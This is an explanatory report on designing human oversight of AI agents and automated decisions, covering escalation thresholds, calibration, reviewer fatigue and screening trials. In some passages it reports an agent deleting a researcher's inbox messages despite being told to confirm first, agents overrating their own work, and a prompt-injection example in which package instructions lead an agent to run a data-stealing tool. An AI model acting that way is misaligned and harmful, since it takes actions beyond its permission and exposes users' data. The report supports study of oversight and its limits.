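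Users seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests that users don't approve plans out of habit, which is a good reason to ask for their judgment at that stage. It doesn't show that they are better at finding errors in plans. Nobody planted known errors in the plans or requests, so the figures don't measure how many bad plans users accepted, or how many of the rejected plans were merely not to their taste. A 3% rejection rate might even be about right if 97% of the commands were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably were. The company's separate trial with 1,053 testers did measure whether people catch a dangerous command. Anthropic published the rejection figures while making automatic review of actions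 the default in its own product, though it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful record of the work. "I just look at the plan," one of them said, and added that what the agent did in between didn't matter. If the council did the same, it would approve "contact the employer about missing payslips" and never learn that the agent had told the employer about the tenant's debts.

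A boundary set in advance can deal with this if software outside the agent enforces it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls such a boundary a "behavioral envelope" and combines it with checkpoints where the agent must stop and wait for a person. Instructing the agent is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway.

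*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) shows how an enforced boundary works in a laboratory. An agent running experiments cannot send anything to the instrument until a person clicks "Approve" on a card listing the samples the agent may use, the objective, the method and the maximum number of injections. After that, the agent works without further approval, while software checks every submission against the limits on the card.

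Boundaries are less useful when their writers avoid committing themselves. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group allowed or denied each action as it came up. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The group that set rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach.

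The group that set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions came back to its members one at a time. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action. Yan compared whole designs, so the study doesn't explain this difference, and some of the actions were as minor as buying $12 travel insurance. But the result is a reason not to leave boundaries to each user. The council's policy manager should decide once that the agent never contacts a landlord without a caseworker's approval.

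Reviewing only the finished result interrupts the work least, and for a draft letter it may be enough. But it comes too late for anything irreversible, and people can check a result diligently without testing the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never generated the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Showing reviewers more of the process doesn't necessarily help. In the last of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps raised people's confidence without meaningfully improving their accuracy.

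Limiting what the agent can do may therefore matter more than asking people to correct it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them. For the council's agent, a sensible arrangement is to enforce limits on everything it does, have a person approve the plan when an application is unusual, and have a person approve individual actions only for the few it can't undo, such as emailing a landlord.

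### Recording the choice as a role

"Human oversight: yes" is a poor entry in an inventory. The five roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* offer a more precise vocabulary, because each role comes with a different kind of control:

- An **operator** directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A **collaborator** plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
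- A **consultant** gives advice and preferences when the agent asks, but the agent leads and the person may have no way to take over directly.
- An **approver** hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants to do something consequential.
- An **observer** can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Organisations have begun to use these roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses all five to describe how autonomous a company's internal agents are, and requires stricter governance at higher levels of autonomy. IMDA uses a version with four roles.

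The council should record the caseworker's role in each task. A caseworker might be a collaborator on hardship cases, an approver for letters to landlords and an observer of routine payments. Where the caseworker is an approver, the council should also list the actions that require approval, because an AI agent can't always identify which actions are consequential.

Listing only a role also leaves out who is accountable. In this framework the "user" can be another AI agent, so an "approver" may not be human. The entry should name the person or post and state what happens if nobody answers.

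### Could a right of appeal replace prior review?

Some would object that the council's inventory still involves too many people. They would have the system decide all routine cases by itself, including refusals, and give anyone who disagrees a strong right of appeal to a human.

This approach has considerable advantages. Most tenants would get their money the same day, and the council could move its caseworkers from checking files that are nearly always right to hearing people who believe something has gone wrong. Those people also bring new information, which is the subject of the fourth question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat accepts a similar arrangement for lower-impact decisions, where a system may decide alone and the department must tell people how to challenge the result.

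But, as Green noted, an appeal depends on the person the system has wronged. If the system wrongly refuses or underpays 600 applicants a year and 5% of them appeal (the share Cigna expected among its patients), appeals will correct at most 30 of those errors. The council could make appealing much easier than Cigna did, but a tenant who doesn't know how the council calculates the benefit can't tell that it is £30 a week too low. Hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment, at least until the council demands the money back.

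Appeals also tend to correct individual cases without changing the rules. A tenant who gets her aunt's gift removed from her income has solved her own problem, but the other 799 households remain underpaid. A tenant may also lose her home before anyone hears her appeal.

So the argument holds for full payments where all the records match, which the council's inventory already lists as automated, but not for refusals and cuts. A caseworker should decide those before they take effect, because a mistake can make someone lose their home. The council should treat any award smaller than the applicant asked for as a partial refusal. Otherwise, the system could approve everyone for too little without any review.

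Where the council relies on appeals, a tenant should be able to start one by phone and keep any existing payments until a person who can change the outcome has decided. Staff should also check a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged, and the policy manager should see every successful appeal, in case the rule itself caused the mistake.

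## Setting the threshold that sends a case to a person

A deployer that lets a system handle routine cases still has to decide which of them a person should see. Deployers usually estimate how likely the system's answer is to be wrong and escalate any case where the estimate exceeds a chosen number, the escalation threshold. Setting the threshold too low makes reviewers spend much of their time on cases the system got right, while setting it too high lets through errors they would have caught.

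Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can decline to answer, for example when a handwritten digit is smudged. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule that the system should decline, or "reject" the case, when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting.

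### From Chow's rule to a number

Suppose a travel insurer in Dublin uses an AI system to settle claims for lost luggage. To set a threshold, it needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the system's answer on this claim is wrong;
- L, the loss if a wrong answer goes through;
- R, the cost of a review;
- c, the catch rate, which is the share of the system's errors that a reviewer detects and corrects.

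If nobody reviews the claim, the expected loss is pL. If somebody does, the insurer pays R and still suffers the loss whenever the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost is R + p(1 − c)L. A review is worthwhile when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

p > R/(cL)

Chow's rule has no term for how often the reviewer catches errors. It sets a single fixed penalty for rejecting a case, which here means sending it to the reviewer, so in effect it assumes that the reviewer catches every error.

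If a wrong settlement costs €500, either to a customer who gets too little or to an insurer who pays too much, and a ten-minute review by a claims handler costs €5, then a perfect reviewer should see every case with more than a 5/500, or 1%, chance of being wrong. Real reviewers miss some errors, and the next section covers how many. If they catch half, the threshold rises to 2% and fewer cases go to review, because each review prevents less harm for the same €5.

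Now suppose the insurer is short of staff and reviews only claims with a chance of error above 4%. Reviewing a claim just below that threshold would cost €5 and save an expected 0.04 × 0.5 × €500, or about €10. The insurer is skipping reviews that would save twice what they cost, which is a good argument for hiring more claims handlers.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that, on a yes-or-no question, sending a case to a person is worthwhile only if doing so is less than half as bad as an error. A system that picks the likelier answer is never more than 50% likely to be wrong by its own estimate, so if review is any worse than that, the system does better by always answering.

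### Reviewers who overturn right answers

At a threshold of 2%, the system may be right on 98 of every 100 borderline claims that it escalates. The reviewer has two chances to correct a mistake and 98 chances to introduce one. Let w be the share of correct answers that reviewers wrongly override, and M the harm from each wrong override. Review then adds an expected cost of (1 − p)wM, and the condition becomes:

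p > (R + wM)/(cL + wM)

If reviewers overturn only 2% of correct answers, and each wrong override also costs €500, the threshold rises from 2% to about 5.8%.

A review at the 4% cut-off still saves €10 in caught errors, but it now costs €5 in time and €9.60 in wrong overrides, so the saving no longer justifies hiring more staff. Before the insurer hires anyone, it should find out how often its reviewers override correct answers.

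### Choosing a threshold without a price

Some losses are hard to express in euros. Franc and colleagues point out that the harm from an error and the burden of rejecting a case may be measured in different units, such as missed tumours and minutes of a doctor's time. They describe two ways to set a threshold without converting one into the other. A deployer can set a maximum error rate for the cases the system decides alone, and escalate as few cases as that allows. Or it can set the share of cases the system must decide alone, because staff can handle only the rest, and minimise the error rate among them. They prove that both methods lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which ranks cases by expected loss and escalates those above a cut-off.

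Researchers call this approach selective classification. The share of cases the system decides alone is its coverage, the average loss on those cases is its selective risk, and a risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. The insurer could draw its own curve from 1,000 old claims whose right answers it knows:

| Claims sent to people | Claims the system decides | Errors among those | Error rate |
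|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| 200 | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 400 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% |

In this made-up example, the 200 most doubtful claims contain 44 of the 60 errors, and the next 200 contain only seven. The second batch still has an error rate of 3.5%, so it would be worth reviewing too under the 2% rule. If the uncertainty estimates were poor, the error rate among the claims the insurer escalated would stay near 6%, however many it escalated.

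Setting the threshold by staff numbers still implies a price for an error, but leaves it unstated. If the insurer reviews only claims above 4% because its staff can't handle more, it is acting as though a wrong settlement cost €250.

### When the estimate of error is itself wrong

The formula requires the true chance of error, but the system supplies only an estimate. A system is calibrated if its estimates match its actual error rates, so that about 5% of the answers with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. The insurer might use separate thresholds if its system were overconfident about refusals but not about payments.

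AI agents have been badly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it worked. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of tasks, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found GPT-5.1 agents overconfident on all five of its benchmarks. Newer models have replaced all of these, so a deployer should measure its own system's calibration on its own cases.

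A deployer can correct a consistent bias. If answers with a stated confidence of 73% succeed 35% of the time, it can relabel them as 35%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a similar correction removed nearly all of the average gap between confidence and success rate. But a threshold works only if the scores also rank wrong answers as riskier than right ones. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often an assessor gave a successful piece of code a higher score than a failed one, and found 58% for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, where chance would give 50%. Recalibration doesn't change that ranking, so escalating the lowest-scoring cases would be little better than picking cases at random.

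One likely reason is that a finished answer looks convincing. On one task, an agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk. Another agent that saw the completed code gave 82%, but the code failed. Voting among models didn't solve the problem. When all three models predicted success or failure in advance, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Telling the assessor to look for bugs cut the share of failures that received a confident pass from 72% to 45%, at roughly twice the cost per task.

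Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) explain in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that agents are harder to calibrate than systems that give a single answer because errors compound from step to step and outside tools add uncertainty. They trained a simple model on features of an agent's whole run, and it improved calibration and ranking on eight benchmarks.

Even a well-calibrated system can fail on unfamiliar cases, because calibration describes an average over past ones. Suppose an airline collapses, leaving no staff to write the lost-baggage reports its passengers need for their insurance claims. In the insurer's old data, a missing report nearly always meant an invalid claim, so the system rejects these claims with 99% confidence. The implied 1% chance of error is below the threshold for sending them to a person. If such claims are one in a thousand, the system could get every one of them wrong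 and its calibration figures would barely change.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the system's uncertainty doesn't account for what the reviewer is good at. A blurred receipt may be as unreadable to a claims handler as to the software, in which case escalating it achieves nothing. *Learning to defer* methods use past answers from both the reviewer and the system to send each case to whichever is likely to do better. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces these methods to work from 2018 and 2020 that trained the system and its deferral rule together. Later methods add a deferral rule to a finished model, which suits a deployer that buys its model from somebody else.

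Handing a whole case to either the system or a person can be a mistake when each has only part of the information needed to decide it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that reads a patient's vital signs and a doctor who has heard the patient's medical history. If the diagnosis depends on both, it would be better for the doctor to add the history and for the system to combine it with the vital signs. Similarly, the insurer's claims handler could phone the airline and enter what they learn into the system, instead of deciding the claim from scratch.

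*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that consulting a person has value only if some opinion they might give would change the action. If a hospital admits everyone whose chance of disease is above 50%, a radiologist's reading that raises a patient's estimated chance from 60% to 90% improves the prediction but doesn't change the decision to admit. A deployer with little reviewing time should therefore look for cases that are close to the point where the decision changes and that this reviewer could plausibly change.

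Saketos and colleagues account for the queue when setting the threshold. In their model, each escalated case delays the ones behind it, so the threshold changes with the backlog, and in a busy period only the least reliable answers are worth sending to experts. They assume that the experts are always right, which overstates the value of every review. A later section covers how a shared team should manage its queue.

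### Rule triggers and random samples

Scores can miss unfamiliar cases, so a deployer needs other ways to send cases to a person. One is a rule trigger, which escalates a case whatever its score. The insurer might escalate every claim above €3,000, every claim involving an airline that has stopped trading, and every claim where the customer asks for a human. Triggers are easy to explain and check, but they cover only situations somebody thought of. They also take up time from the same reviewers who handle cases escalated by score, so the insurer should drop a trigger that keeps producing cases with nothing wrong.

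Saketos and colleagues describe how, if people check only the escalated cases, a few lucky results can make the system look more accurate at some confidence level than it is. The system then stops escalating cases at that level, so no new evidence corrects the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate until enough cases have been reviewed. A simpler protection is to have people review a random sample of the cases that the system decided alone, which can also reveal problems that nobody thought of.

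If 300 randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the insurer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such claims are wrong. This assumes the checkers find every error. If they find only half, the limit rises to 2%, so sampled cases need a slower and more thorough check than ordinary ones. A sample of 300 would also probably contain none of the claims from the collapsed airline, which make up one in a thousand. The insurer may first learn of errors in those claims from customer complaints.

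### Reviewers who tire

So far we have assumed that the catch rate stays the same however many cases each reviewer gets. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. Turan chose 125 actions, mostly hard cases, that a programming agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and labelled each as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model together then scored the risk of each action from 0 to 100.

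Turan also had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because these reviewers were simulated, the figure is weak evidence of how far real engineers would agree. It illustrates a difficulty with p, though, since a "chance of error" means little until the deployer decides what counts as an error.

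With a tireless reviewer, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan had set the cost of letting a forbidden action through at 50 times the cost of a false alarm, and the scores weren't good enough to clear many actions at that price. Turan then simulated a reviewer whose reliability r falls with the number of reviews already done, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60% after 45 reviews and reaches 20% after 65.

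| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was less safe than escalating 64 to 72%. No real person reviewed anything in this experiment, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. The formula is also crude, since it assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes and that a tired one never recovers, even after a break. The percentages come from 125 deliberately awkward actions, so they are not a sound basis for a policy.

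It is still plausible that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as they review more cases. If so, an extra review costs more than R, because it lowers the catch rate on the cases that follow. If the Dublin insurer's reviewers tired until they caught only 20% of errors, its basic threshold would rise from 2% to 5%. A deployer could escalate fewer cases or give each reviewer fewer of them, but to choose well, it needs to know how its own reviewers' catch rate changes over a shift.

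### A threshold tested on 100,000 women

The best evidence on a working threshold comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which an AI system, Transpara, helped decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

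Radiologists also saw the score, and for the higher scores they could turn on marks around suspicious areas. The software flagged examinations scoring above 9.8, roughly the top 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination went through the standard procedure, a sensible default for any system.

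An interim safety analysis, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, shows how sharply the scores separated the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
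| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for all participants. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They found 338 cancers with the AI procedure and 262 without it, with nearly equal numbers of false alarms (772 and 765).

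The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, because finding more cancers at screening isn't enough if dangerous ones are still missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could be chance, since the statistical interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, but the AI group's result met the trial's test for being no worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt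 the method.

This is strong evidence for the whole procedure, but it doesn't isolate the threshold's effect. The marks on the images may account for many of the extra cancers, and the trial tested only one cut-off. A radiologist also read every examination, so MASAI doesn't show what would happen if no one read the low-scoring ones. Lång and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which only 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10, so more than half would have been below the cut-off.

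### Who bears each kind of error

At 50 examinations an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would need about 600 hours to read the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or roughly 100 hours for each cancer found. A health service can't decide from statistics alone whether to spend those 100 hours on this or on patients who are waiting for a biopsy.

Shah and colleagues used the same model, five radiologists and 500 chest X-rays throughout, and changed only the weight given to each kind of error. If a missed disease and a false alarm count equally, the model should treat a patient as ill when the chance of disease exceeds 1/2. This cut-off falls to 1/6 if a missed disease counts five times as much as a false alarm, and rises to 5/6 if the weights are reversed. The weights also affect which cases are worth a radiologist's review. At a cut-off of 5/6, the radiologist's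 opinion had no estimated value for the decision in 97% of the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most.

Setting L takes most of the judgment in the escalation formula, because the deployer has to decide whose losses to count. When the Dublin insurer wrongly refuses a €500 claim, the customer bears the loss. If only 5% of customers appeal, the share Cigna expected, a wrong refusal costs the insurer about €25 on average. With L at €25 and reviewers who catch half the errors, the threshold for reviewing a refusal is 40%. Counting the customer's loss brings it back to 2%. A wrong payment costs the insurer the full €500, so an insurer that counted only its own losses would check payments carefully but rarely check refusals. L should include everyone's losses, and the deployer should write down how it arrived at the number.

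### Who may change the number

Setting the threshold is a rule decision, and it needs a named owner who answers for the errors on both sides of it. At the insurer this might be the head of claims. It shouldn't be the supervisor of the review team, because raising the threshold shrinks that team's backlog. A large increase amounts to a scope decision and needs approval at that level.

Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts the threshold to the backlog, but it also makes a customer's chance of human review depend on how busy the week is. The owner could let the threshold move between 2% and 3%, for example, and require a signature for anything higher.

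A supplier's software update can change which cases a threshold sends to a person, even if the threshold number stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software used in the MASAI trial. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave that score to 93.5%. A score can also mean something different in a new place. The supplier had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations in each group, but in MASAI only 7.2% scored 10. A deployer should therefore re-test its threshold after every update, using stored cases with known outcomes. Lång and colleagues planned to keep the trial's images for this purpose.

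The researchers also set their limits in advance. The trial could have stopped early if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in normal screening. To pass its main test, the trial had to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The 20% limit accepts some risk to patients in exchange for less work for radiologists. People can disagree with that limit, but they can see it, and the researchers couldn't change it once the results came in.

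A change to a threshold needs a similar record. If the insurer raised its cut-off during a staff shortage, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | From 2% to 4%, for luggage claims only |
| Decided by | Head of claims, by name |
| Reason | Three of eleven claims handlers are away |
| Duration | 1 December to 31 January, then back to 2% |
| Assumptions | An error costs €500 and a review €5; reviewers catch half the errors and overturn no correct answers |
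| Effect on workload | 800 fewer reviews a month, saving €4,000 |
| Effect on errors | About 11 more uncorrected errors a month, costing €5,600 |
| Who bears them | Mostly customers whose claims the system wrongly refuses |
| Software | Version number, and date of the last re-test |
| Check | Random sample of 300 claims scored between 2% and 4%; restore the old threshold if more than 5% are wrong |

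By these figures the change loses €1,600 a month. The head of claims may still have to make it, because the insurer can't hire and train three people by December. In that case the end date matters most, because without one the insurer could still be using the emergency threshold long after the three claims handlers return.

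## Reviewing the cases sent to a person

The Dublin insurer assumed that claims handlers catch half of the system's errors when it set its escalation threshold. In a recent trial, people approving an AI agent's actions caught about one in seven of its errors.

### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic ran the trial before it made automatic review, which it calls auto mode, the default in Claude Code in August 2026. Auto mode sends each proposed action to a classifier. The classifier is a model trained to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

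Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused the agent's requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

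The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The insurer's basic threshold would rise from 2% to about 7.4% if the catch rate were 13.6%, and to 20% if the catch rate were 5%. With a 20% threshold, the insurer would have little reason to pay for most of its reviews.

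The testers also caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Having a person check the commands it allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Approval fatigue probably explains most of the fall from 17% to 5%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

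### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic built the classifier, commissioned the study and sells the product. The dangerous commands were also obvious, which probably suited a classifier designed to block such commands. The trial gives no false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The testers were not working on their own code. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care too. The testers also faced a single dangerous command, planted among routine requests. A claims handler who gets 20 doubtful files a day expects problems in some of them, and might catch a much larger share.

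The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An outside firm hired by Anthropic made 720 such attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" with a tool that secretly steals data, and doubts that any classifier could stop such an attack.

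*Measuring the Permission Gate* is an independent test of an earlier version of auto mode. It used deliberately ambiguous cases, in which the user's intention was clear but not which files or systems the agent could touch. The classifier missed significantly more than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real traffic, mainly because it did not monitor file edits. The classifier's advantage over people may therefore be smaller when the danger is harder to recognise, though nobody has tested people on the same cases.

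Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session's harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages depend on which sessions the company's systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones. The rates would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. Users also choose their mode, and those who approve actions manually may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the trial.

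### Experts who receive wrong advice

Radiologists have years of training and a strong reason to get the answer right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

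| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect would probably be smaller in real screening, because the researchers made up the suggestions, their 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

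Experience protected doctors more against the AI's mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine doctors and 20 brain scans. When the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery), inexperienced doctors called the scan normal in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3%. Very experienced doctors still called it normal in 63.3%. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, the study is too small to settle how much experience a reviewer needs.

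A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a case. Sánchez reports that ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in a clinic. A deployer that checks only how its reviewers respond to wrong alerts would miss this problem.

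People defer to human experts as well as to machines. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Replacing the system with a confident senior colleague might therefore not help much.

### Overseers who follow their own preferences

Reviewers who resist the system can do badly too. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. They had 528 "applicants" add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money, then used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well.

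The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose whom to hire or lend to, and received a payment that depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

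The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they weren't very ready to follow either. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever AI they had.

The AI nevertheless influenced the professionals' choices. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' stated preferences also affected their choices, about equally in all three groups.

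Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed more algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, than automation bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes more broadly that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. A high override rate therefore isn't evidence of good review, because reviewers may be replacing the system's biases with their own.

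In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A deployer can provide that guidance with fairly little effort, for example by listing the facts that justify an override and those, such as nationality, that never do.

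### When people and systems do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in most human review.

They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

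One set of experiments shows both patterns, with the AI equally accurate in each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI if they are good at the task themselves, but not if they are worse at it than the AI.

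Most of that research predates the wide use of generative AI. A newer synthesis by the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative systems and finds much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong.

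People usually perform better with AI than alone. But if a system outperforms its reviewers, letting them make the final decision on every case will probably make the average result worse. This will apply to more deployers as systems improve. These averages measure only task performance and leave out other reasons for involving a person, such as giving a tenant someone who will listen.

They also cover many ways of working together. In the 2026 synthesis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this analysis was exploratory and can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. For the insurer, dividing the work would mean that the system compares the receipts while the handler phones the airline, instead of both deciding the whole claim.

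Some of the clearest gains are in medicine. Besides the MASAI trial, Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software marked possible growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). Doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found that most of 140 studies reported benefits from human-AI teams, usually on short-term measures rather than patient outcomes.

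Doctors gained much less from AI when they had to work out a diagnosis. In a trial of 50 physicians working through written cases, those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

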